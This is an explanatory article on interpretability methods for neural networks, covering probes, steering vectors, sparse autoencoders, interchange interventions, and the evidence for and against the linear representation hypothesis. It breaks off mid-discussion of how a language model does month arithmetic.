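# Assumptions about how neural networks encode information, and what they do to interpretability claims

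## What a method must assume before it can read an activation

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of this work involves examining the numbers a network computes between input and output, and arguing that some of them represent things such as the grammatical number of a noun or the colour of a disc on a game board. Nobody assigns these meanings in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A researcher looking for the disc's colour must therefore decide what form it could take, such as the value of one number, a weighted sum of many, or a more complicated function of them all. What a method can find depends on this assumption about the network.

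### Layers, activations and features

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers and returns another, so h₂ = f₁(h₁), h₃ = f₂(h₂) and so on. The last layer returns the network's output, for example a probability for every possible next word. The vector a layer produces for a given input is called an activation, and each entry is the value of one neuron. BERT, an early language model, produces 768 such numbers per layer for each piece of text in its input. An activation is a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each neuron in the layer. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons.

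Most current language models are transformers, and researchers mostly study their residual stream. Each position in the text has its own residual stream vector, and every component of every layer adds its output to it. Attention modules bring in information from other positions, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs, small networks with their own hidden layer) transform the vector in place.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, splits a network at the layer of interest. Everything before the split is an encoder, which turns the input into an activation, and everything after it is a decoder, which turns the activation into an output. This separates what the activation contains from what the decoder does with it, which are easy to confuse.

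A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate variable of the computation, that a researcher looks for in the activations. Papers use the word differently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses it about this broadly, for any concept or relation that earlier work has tried to measure or manipulate inside a network. Barez and colleagues use it only for a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects the model's behaviour. Saying that a model "has a feature" for deception makes a claim about the model's behaviour under this definition, but not under the broader one. A feature's encoding is how its values correspond to activations, and an encoding assumption is whatever a method assumes about that correspondence before analysing the data.

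### The probe, and the difference between presence and use

The probe, the oldest of the common tools, is a separate model that a researcher trains to predict a feature from activations. The researcher runs the frozen network on labelled inputs, records the activations at one layer, trains the probe on pairs of activation and label, and tests it on held-out pairs. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned in training, and g turns the result into a prediction. With two classes, this is a threshold on a weighted sum of neurons. An MLP probe replaces W with one or more non-linear layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that probes have recovered parse trees, factual associations, and the correct answer when a model has produced a false one.

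A probe's high accuracy on held-out inputs is evidence that the activation contains information about the feature, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network uses that information. Harding proposes three criteria for activations to represent a property. They must bear information about the property. The system must use that information to perform its task. It must also be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property, so that an error in the activation can explain an error in the output. A probe on its own addresses only the first criterion.

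Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, offer an unusually clean case because the task has a known solution. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, a model needs the identity of the most recent bracket that is still open. It can do this without knowing the depth, meaning the number of brackets open at that point. Probes still recovered depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions that the depth probe had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking a randomly chosen connection.

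The result has limits. Sharma and colleagues also intervened inside the attention computation and found that the decodable directions did help determine where attention goes. So a feature can be unnecessary along one pathway but used along another. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that unchanged behaviour after a deletion does not prove the information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. The models in the bracket experiment were also tiny, with two layers and one attention head each.

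Similar gaps appear in less artificial settings. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of a set of trials that the language model had answered wrongly, 37 times the chance rate. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. At the middle layers, replacing the parts of the activation that belong to the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. At the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

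### Tools that change the activation or take it apart

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to an activation to shift the network's behaviour. Researchers usually compute it by subtracting the mean activation for inputs that do not show some behaviour from the mean for inputs that do: v = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | no behaviour). While the network runs, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and later layers use the changed activation. Barez and colleagues report that such vectors reliably change refusal, helpfulness and style. A shift in the output shows that the network is sensitive to that direction, which a probe cannot show. Steering also assumes that the same addition moves the feature the same way from every starting point.

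Unlike probes and steering vectors, a sparse autoencoder does not need a researcher who already has a feature in mind. It is a network trained to rebuild an activation h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which typically has several times more directions than there are neurons. The encoder computes the weights z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the decoder returns Dz, where each column of D is one dictionary direction. Standard training minimises the squared error between h and Dz plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. A common score for the reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Researchers then name a dictionary entry by inspecting the inputs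 on which it is most active. The best-known entry, from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its weight steers the model's text towards the bridge.

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about how a network computes its answer. The hypothesis is a small algorithm with named intermediate variables, each of which the researcher assigns to part of the activation. The researcher then runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces one of these parts with the same part from a run on another input, the source. If the assignment is right, this swap should have the same effect on the network's output as swapping the corresponding variable has on the algorithm's. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

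*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the test with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. Its output layer adds the two neurons, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. The network gets every input right. One hypothesis is that neuron 1 holds p and neuron 2 holds q. For the base "p false, q true" the neurons take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and for the source "both true" they take 0.60 and 1.28. Copying neuron 1 from source to base gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false", but the algorithm outputs "true" when p is switched to true. The hypothesis fails only because of the coordinates. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives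 two new coordinates that are exactly p and q. Copying the first of these from source to base and rotating forward again gives a result of 0.08, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns such a rotation. For each pair of base and source, the method rotates both activations, copies a chosen number of the rotated coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation, to make the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that also learns the number.

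The gain over working neuron by neuron can be large. One test task was to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, with the objects equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The hypothesised algorithm checks each pair for equality and compares the results. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, distributed alignment search reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1.00 at the first layer, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons and 0.73 for the best neuron-aligned version of the learned rotations. Guessing gives about 0.50. These are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit the rotation, so they show what a rotation can achieve rather than its average performance.

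A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that expresses an activation in new coordinates, some of which are claimed to hold a given variable. Geiger and colleagues define alignment maps to allow any invertible function, but they used only rotations because these are easier to implement. This restriction matters a great deal, because unrestricted maps can make almost any algorithm fit almost any network.

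### Three hypotheses about encoding

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses about how networks encode information, each including the previous one as a special case.

| Hypothesis | Where the feature sits | Tools that lean on it |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged bases | In single neurons or separate groups of neurons | Interchange interventions on chosen neurons |
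| Linear representation | In directions or flat subspaces of activation space | Linear probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders, distributed alignment search with rotations |
| Non-linear representation | In any function of the activation, curved or not | MLP probes, interchange interventions through non-linear alignment maps |

There are both empirical and architectural reasons to interpret single neurons. Early studies of language models found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Inside an MLP, a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status. The residual stream has no such operation, and nothing obvious favours one set of axes over a rotated one. But many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which is the main reason researchers moved on to directions.

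One argument for linear encodings is that each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the current activation before applying anything non-linear, so any feature that a weighted sum can read is immediately available to that layer. This makes linear encodings convenient, but networks are non-linear functions, as Sutter and colleagues stress, and nothing guarantees that a single weighted sum can read everything of interest in them. Versions of the linear representation hypothesis also differ greatly in strength, depending mainly on whether they cover all features or only some.

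*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also distinguishes two ideas covered by the word "linear". The first is that an activation is a sum of feature directions, and the second is that a linear function can recover each feature from the activation. A sparse autoencoder builds the first idea into its decoder, whereas a linear probe depends on the second.

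A tool that relies on a hypothesis can still run when the hypothesis is false. A linear probe, for example, returns an accuracy however the feature is encoded. The hypothesis matters when someone interprets that accuracy, especially if they take a low one to mean that the feature is missing. According to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers often read low accuracy as a sign that the property is either absent from the activations or not usable. With a linear probe, that reading holds only if the feature would have to be encoded linearly when present. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accordingly treats a successful probe as good evidence that information is present, but a failed one as poor evidence that it is absent.

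Unlike the methods in the table, swapping a layer's entire activation requires no assumption about the encoding, because the researcher doesn't have to single out any part of it. But the swap changes everything in the activation at once, so it can't isolate a feature. To say which part of an activation carries what, a researcher has to assume something about the form of the encoding.

### A feature that no linear threshold can read

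A layer with two neurons can show how much the choice of assumption matters. Let its activation be (a, b), where a and b are each +1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally likely. The feature is present when a and b have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and absent for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Plotted on a plane, the four activations are the corners of a square, and the two with the feature are diagonally opposite.

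A linear probe answers "same" when w₁a + w₂b + c is greater than zero and "different" when it is less. To be right about both "same" corners it needs

w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0,

and adding these gives c > 0. To be right about both "different" corners it needs

w₁ − w₂ + c < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c < 0,

and adding these gives c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both demands, so a linear threshold gets at most three corners right. Three is possible: the rule "same if a + b > 1" errs only on (−1, −1). The best linear probe therefore scores 75%, where guessing scores 50%. A difference-of-means steering vector does worse still. The "same" corners average to (0, 0) and so do the "different" ones, which makes the vector zero.

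The product ab, by contrast, recovers the feature exactly, since it is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. It also gives an alignment map that rewrites each activation (a, b) as (a, ab). This map loses no information on these four points, because b always equals a times ab. The second coordinate of the new pair holds the feature by itself. Copying that coordinate from a source to a base and converting back always yields one of the four original activations, with the feature set to the source's value and the base's a unchanged.

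Features of this shape also occur outside toy examples. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for distinguishing black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached 99% at the fourth layer when distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's. The two labels differ by the kind of product described above, since a disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. A researcher who had tested only for black and white might have concluded that the model kept no good record of the board.

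A more flexible readout has its own problem, which the same four points illustrate. There are 16 ways to label them "yes" or "no". A linear threshold can reproduce 14, all except "same sign" and its opposite, so even its success is not very surprising. A readout that can also use the product of a and b can reproduce all 16, including labellings that no one would call features, whatever the later layers do with a and b. A linear probe that stops at 75% therefore doesn't show whether the feature is missing from the activation or present in a form that a threshold cannot read. Nor does a perfect non-linear readout show whether the network computed the feature or the readout computed it from a and b.

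## What the linear representation hypothesis says

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode features as directions or linear subspaces of activation space. The hypothesis has several versions of different strength, which differ in how many features they cover, which layers they apply to, and whether "linear" describes how a network stores a feature or how a later layer or a probe reads it. Evidence for one version may not support another.

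### From word vectors to a general claim

The idea predates its name. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues examined the vectors a language model had learned for words. Subtracting the vector for "king" from the one for "queen" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman". This suggested that a single direction v represented the change from male to female, so that queen ≈ king + v. But how well such arithmetic works depends on the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one.

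The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread after Elhage and colleagues published *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase that year and 447 in 2025. Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space. Their wording doesn't specify whether this applies to every feature, and in 2024 Lewis Smith distinguished the two readings. In the strong form, all the features a network uses are linear directions, while in the weak form, some of them are.

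One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form as Smith states it, and researchers have reported several, including a circular encoding of the days of the week. Barez and colleagues word the strong form more softly. In their version, linear features are the best way to represent every concept, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of the features' directions. Refuting this version requires an alternative that describes a concept better, not just a departure from a straight line. They still conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings and not a universal law.

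### Word pairs and the last layer

Park and colleagues (2024) made the hypothesis precise for concepts with two opposing values, such as male and female. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, and they distinguish three claims about it:

- Subspace: the difference vectors of all the pairs lie along a common direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from the activation.
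- Intervention: adding a steering vector changes the concept in the model's output and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

Their main theoretical result is that, with a suitable way of measuring lengths and angles, a single direction serves all three purposes. The proof depends on the form of a language model's final step. The model gives each possible next word y a score, which is the dot product of the last activation h with a learned vector u(y). It then converts the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. When we compare two words, the sum cancels and leaves

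log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)).

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so the last activation encodes the model's preference between any two words linearly, regardless of what the model has learned. Whether the direction for "king" and "queen" also works for "man" and "woman" and the other pairs is an empirical question. In the language model LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues found shared directions for gender, translation between languages, and the relation of a country to its capital, but not for the relation of a part to its whole.

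No such formula holds for earlier layers, because non-linear computation lies between them and the output. Lee and colleagues stress that Park and colleagues' theorems cover only the last layer, so the theorems don't justify using a linear probe in the middle of a network. The definition by word pairs also leaves out many features that researchers care about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite to pair it with.

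Park and colleagues reported that concepts which can vary independently have perpendicular directions. Golechha and Nandi (2024) then observed that random concepts have nearly perpendicular directions too, which weakens the finding as evidence that the directions reflect meaning. Almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### A claim about one feature in one place

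Lee and colleagues object that the weak form, the version most papers rely on, cannot be falsified. If a researcher finds a feature that no direction captures, a defender can reply that the hypothesis only covers some features. Finding a direction for one feature also does not show that a related feature has one. For example, a direction for gender in word pairs such as "king" and "queen" does not establish a direction for gender bias in sentences about nurses. A result for one model may also not hold for its successor.

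The weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, needs only one good example to be true, and there are many. But it isn't enough to justify using linear tools to study a particular feature, which requires that feature to be linear in the layer being studied. Lee and colleagues list far more papers that invoke the hypothesis to justify linear tools than papers that test it.

Their remedy is to state the hypothesis separately for each case. A claim must name a model, a location in it, a feature, and a distribution of inputs. It must also say which of two things it asserts:

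- Formation: there are weights W and an offset b such that Wh + b predicts the feature's value with an average error of at most ε over the named inputs, where h is the activation and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance.
- Use: a specified intervention on that representation changes the model's output in the way that changing the feature should.

A linear probe tests whether a network forms a linear representation of a feature, whereas steering and interchange interventions test whether the network uses it. Both kinds of test are necessary because their results can differ. In the bracket-matching transformers, probes could read nesting depth, but deleting the depth directions did not hurt performance.

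This version is falsifiable but less general. It splits one hypothesis into a very large number of small ones, and confirming a thousand of them does not logically guarantee that the next is true. The result also depends heavily on the tolerance ε. A probe with 90% accuracy refutes the claim at ε = 0.05 and confirms it at ε = 0.15.

### Othello and the choice of feature

Othello-GPT provides the best-known case of a feature that looked non-linear but turned out to be linear. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model received only lists of moves, without a board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move.

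In the first study of the model, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes performed poorly but MLP probes performed well, which suggested that the model tracked the board but encoded it non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", meaning the current player's discs and the opponent's, and linear probes' accuracy rose from at most 75% to 99% at the fourth layer.

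The second pair of labels fits the model better because the rules of the game are the same for both players once the colours are swapped. Predicting a legal move requires information about which discs belong to the player moving next, but not their colour. Colour also depends on whose turn it is, so a direction that gives a disc's colour on black's turns gives it with the sign reversed on white's. Colour would have been easy to decode with a linear probe trained only on positions with black to move.

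Under the formal definition, with a 5% error tolerance, the fourth layer linearly represents "mine" but not "black", even though the model and the games are the same in both cases. A linear probe may therefore fail because it targets a combination of two features, each of which the network encodes linearly.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proposes this as a general explanation. On this view, networks encode basic features linearly, and properties that seem non-linear are combinations of those features that take further computation to work out. Like the word "some" in the weak form, this proposal makes the hypothesis hard to refute. After any failure, a researcher can look for new labels until a linear probe succeeds, and with enough candidate labels one will succeed by luck. The relabelling in Othello is convincing because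 the rules of the game give an independent reason for using "mine" and "yours", which a researcher could have argued for before training any probes.

### Stored linearly, but not read linearly

Even for a well-chosen feature, storing it linearly and reading it linearly are different things, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* defines each exactly. Let z₁, …, z_m be the values of m features for some input. The network stores them linearly if each has a fixed direction aᵢ and the activation is the sum

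h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.

The features are linearly readable if each also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with h is within ε of zᵢ, for every input in a given set. The paper calls these properties linear representation and linear accessibility.

A network can store a feature linearly even when no linear probe can read it, and a single neuron is enough to show this. Suppose the neuron stores two features, each either 0 or 1, as h = z₁ + 2z₂. The storage is linear because each feature adds a fixed amount to h, and no information is lost because the four combinations give four different values, 0, 1, 2 and 3. A threshold can read the second feature, which is present exactly when h is at least 2. No threshold can read the first, which is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2. Reading it means checking whether h is odd, which is a non-linear operation, so a linear probe would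 miss it. Steering still works, because adding 1 to h switches the first feature on whenever it is off.

Networks have a reason to store features in such a crowded way. The superposition hypothesis is that a layer holds many more features than it has neurons. This is possible if only a few of the features are active on any one input, as seems plausible for text, where a sentence about tennis has nothing to do with most other subjects. The directions can't then all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly disturbs the reading of the others. When we apply the probe vector for feature i, we obtain

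bᵢ · h = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over the other active features j.

The last part is called interference. How many neurons a layer needs depends on how the reader copes with it.

If the features can be read from the neurons by any method, classical results on compressed sensing apply. Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a small number of measurements. When at most k of m features are active, a constant multiple of k log(m/k) neurons is enough. The recovery method is a nonlinear search among all the feature values that would produce the observed activation, and it picks the set whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

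*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the number of neurons must grow roughly with the square of k if features can be read only by taking weighted sums. A number proportional to k² log m is enough, and at least a number proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. The lower bound holds for any choice of feature directions and probe vectors, and applying a threshold or a function such as ReLU after the weighted sum doesn't remove it.

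The argument that k² log m is enough is short. Choose every direction at random, with entries of +1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the number of neurons, and use the same vectors as probes. Each direction has length 1. With enough neurons, every pair has a dot product smaller than some chosen μ. At most k features are active, so the interference is less than kμ, and choosing μ = ε/k keeps the total error below ε. The proof shows that

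d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m − ln δ)

neurons suffice for this to happen with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose there are a million features, at most 10 are active at once, and ε is 0.5, so that a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 separates active features from inactive ones. Then μ = 0.5/10 = 0.05 and 2/μ² = 800. For δ = 0.01, the bracket is 27.63 + 4.61 = 32.24, and d is about 25,800. With 20 features active, μ halves and d quadruples to about 103,200. Increasing the total number of features increases d much less. Ten million features with 10 active would need only about 3,700 more neurons than one million.

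These figures far exceed the few thousand neurons typical of a language model's activations, but they come from a very strict requirement that the readout work for every possible combination of 10 features out of a million, including combinations that never occur. Vompa relaxes this requirement by considering one fixed combination of k active features. If directions are again drawn at random and there is no other noise, (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ) neurons are enough to read all m features correctly with probability 1 − δ. This number grows in proportion to k rather than k².

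| Requirement, for a million features | 10 active | 20 active |
|---|---|---|
| Any readout, every combination: k ln(m/k), times an unspecified constant | 115 | 216 |
| Linear readout, one given combination, 99% probability | 1,530 | 3,060 |
| Linear readout, every combination | 25,800 | 103,200 |

The numbers in the two linear rows are sufficient but not the smallest possible, and the first row omits a constant, so how each row grows is more informative than the exact ratios. The comparison still suggests that linear reading from a layer with 1,530 neurons could be correct for most combinations and fail on some. Vompa notes that training may place features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", in similar directions, where the interference helps. It doesn't help with an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July", so a linear probe could do well on ordinary test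 data and fail on the unusual inputs it was needed for. Vompa acknowledges that the connection to real language models is speculative, since their directions come from training and may not be spread out like random ones.

### Reading a feature and writing it

If storage is separated from readability, a feature can also have two directions, one along which the network writes it and another along which a probe reads it. Suppose two neurons store "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). To read "cat" without interference from "happy", a probe vector must be perpendicular to the "happy" direction. The vector (1, −1) works because its dot product is 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction. Similarly, the probe vector for "happy" is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the "cat" direction.

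If a researcher now steers with the "cat" probe by adding (1, −1) to the activation, the reading for "cat" rises by 2, but the reading for "happy" falls by 1. Adding the storage direction (1, 0) would have raised "cat" by 1 and left "happy" unchanged. A feature's probe and storage directions can differ much more than in this example. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* constructs cases in which they are almost perpendicular, while the storage directions of different features are almost parallel. A feature's two directions must converge as the permitted error goes to zero if all the vectors have length 1, but a trained network may not meet this condition.

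The decoder in a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are stored linearly, and the standard one-step encoder assumes that a linear readout is good enough to find them. A language model with many layers can apply several non-linear steps, so it might use features packed too densely for such an encoder to find.

Vompa tested encoders that refine their estimate over several steps, with the same limit of 32 active dictionary entries as the standard encoder. On activations from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, the fraction of variance explained rose from 0.70 to 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, it was already about 0.999, but replacing the model's activations with the standard encoder's reconstruction still raised its prediction error, measured as cross-entropy loss, by 0.100. The increase was 0.041 with an encoder that picks one dictionary entry at a time and subtracts its contribution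 before picking the next, but 0.132 with a different scheme that uses 16 refinement steps. We would expect the improvements if some features are stored linearly but are hard to read in one step. However, an encoder that does more computation may fit activations better for other reasons, and the mixed results on Qwen3-4B show that extra steps do not always help.

### Why networks might encode features linearly

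The argument from convenience is that the next layer can read a linear feature with one weighted sum. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* points out that a layer with a few thousand neurons computes only a few thousand weighted sums, so it cannot read a million features one by one. Convenience therefore explains why a network would represent features linearly when the next layer needs them individually, but it gives less reason to expect this of the others.

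Jiang and colleagues (2024) also showed that training a model to predict the next word, with the final step described above, favours linear structure. Their analysis again covers only the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which probing and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers and weakened towards the end. In a 28-layer model, probes and steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, persuasion and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Several of the reported non-linear encodings, by contrast, come from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

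Results on capacity show that the number of features a layer can store and read linearly grows exponentially with the number of neurons. This answers one possible objection to the hypothesis, that linear encodings are too wasteful for a model that has to track a huge number of concepts. The hypothesis is therefore feasible, but these results are not evidence that networks use their capacity this way.

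### Evidence from trained models

Most of the direct evidence consists of features for which a linear tool worked. Lee and colleagues' list includes the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 and Pythia, the latitude and longitude of places in LLaMA-2 and Pythia, and political perspective in three 7-billion-parameter models. The range of models and subjects makes it hard to dismiss these results as accidents. But researchers chose the features, so we can't use the list to estimate what share of a model's features are linear.

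Some researchers have used statistical tests to go beyond individual successes. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that the embeddings they tested line up more closely with attributes such as gender, age and occupation than with randomly shuffled versions of those attributes. Lee and colleagues reply that such a test only rules out the shuffled alternative. It does not establish that the structure is linear throughout.

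*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of a few directions from one large dictionary, and works out what sparse autoencoders should find if this is true. The assumption is about how features are stored, so they must be recoverable from the activation, but not necessarily by a linear readout. If the inputs are varied enough to include every combination of features, the dictionary is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations equally well must use at least twice as many entries on some input.

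In their example, someone who usually sees trees next to pavements might save space by giving "tree beside a pavement" a single entry. But describing a tree on its own then takes two entries, the combined one and a correction that removes the pavement. Separate entries for "tree" and "pavement" take less space once the scenes vary.

If the assumption holds, a sparse autoencoder with a small dictionary should find the most common of the true features, and larger dictionaries should keep them and add rarer ones. This prediction runs against a common complaint that sparse autoencoders find different features each time they are trained. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce different dictionaries, and a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two embedding models, which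 turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. Some broad features that disappeared as the dictionary grew returned when it grew further, as the theory predicts.

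These results count against the view that sparse autoencoder features are mere products of the training run, but they are weaker evidence for the full assumption. The theory predicts that "many" features will match but gives no number below which it would fail. The 30% of features without matches in every larger dictionary could be training errors or signs of structure that the theory leaves out. Stable features could also appear in a network that stores only part of its information linearly. The tests used vectors that represent whole texts, which may differ from the intermediate activations of a model that generates text.

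Merullo and colleagues (2025) asked a different question, namely when linear structure appears. They studied facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a country, "has the capital", and a city. Their test was whether one matrix W and one offset b, fixed for the whole relation, could turn the model's activation for any subject into its activation for the matching object:

object activation ≈ W × subject activation + b.

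This is another meaning of "linear", in which the relation corresponds to a map from one activation to another rather than to a single direction. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) had found that such maps succeed for some relations, including countries and capitals, and fail for others, including companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both well. Merullo and colleagues found that in the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, the maps tend to work when the subject and object often appear together in the training data, and to fail when they rarely do.

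Researchers can use this finding to predict where the hypothesis will hold and where it will not, and can check those predictions on new relations and new models. Lee and colleagues note that the finding is a correlation and that frequency may not be the only factor. A failed linear test does not show that a model lacks the information. The models could name the chief executives of companies for which no linear map worked, so they must have held that information in some form that the test did not detect.

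## Encodings that are not single directions

Researchers have worked out how networks encode a few variables that no single direction captures. The encodings closest to a single direction are circles, which need a plane rather than a line. At the other extreme, several variables share the same directions and differ only in scale.

A linear probe can often read a variable that has a flat subspace to itself, and a researcher can swap the variable by rotating the activation and copying some coordinates. This holds even if the variable's values form a curve inside that subspace. Without such a subspace, both methods can fail even though the activation contains all the information about the variable.

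### Circles and spirals

The days of the week repeat in a cycle, so they fit badly on a line, which would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are adjacent. Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that language models represent the days in a circle. Lee and colleagues list circles for weekdays and months in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

In an idealised version, we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and place day k at the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)) in a plane. Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so that coordinate alone is not enough to distinguish them. Moving forward one day means rotating by about 51 degrees, whereas it would mean adding a fixed vector if the days were encoded along a single direction.

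A linear probe can still read the day. The dot product with Monday's position is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. The same method works for the other days.

A plane can also hold two unrelated features, such as a noun's number along one axis and its gender along the other. Engels and colleagues argued that some multi-dimensional features are irreducible, meaning they cannot be split up this way. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation of the plane gives two coordinates that vary independently or are never both active at once. The weekday circle meets neither condition. After any rotation, the squares of the two coordinates add up to 1, so when one is near 1 the other must be near 0, and both are nonzero on at least six of the seven days. A test for independence has to detect any kind of statistical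 dependence, not just correlation, because the coordinates of equally spaced points on a circle always have zero correlation.

Circles are compatible with versions of the linear representation hypothesis that allow subspaces as well as single directions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the hypothesis's claim that networks represent features as directions from its claim that each feature is one-dimensional. Circles contradict only the second claim. Chris Olah, who helped popularise the hypothesis, argued in 2024 that the first is more important.

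Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported a spiral for numbers. According to Lee and colleagues' list, it appears in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA-3 8B when these models add two-digit numbers. A spiral combines a circle with a straight axis. In its simplest form it places the number n at

(n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

where T is the number of steps in one turn. If T is 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 lie directly above one another, the position on the circle gives the last digit, and the height gives the size. The whole curve fits in three dimensions.

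Several studies have found that models encode numbers on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Researchers call the sine and cosine coordinates of these circles Fourier features. Short periods help distinguish neighbouring numbers, since 41 and 42 are only 3.6 degrees apart on a circle of period 100 but 36 degrees apart on one of period 10. Long periods help distinguish numbers such as 41 and 51, which fall on the same point of the period-10 circle. The period of 2 needs one dimension, because it only alternates between even and odd, and the other five need two each, so all six fit in an 11-dimensional subspace.

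### A circle that the calculation does not use

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to work out what month is six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They had tested whether the model uses rotation, as a circle of weekdays might suggest. With that method, it would find the day three days after Friday by rotating a point three-sevenths of the way round the circle.

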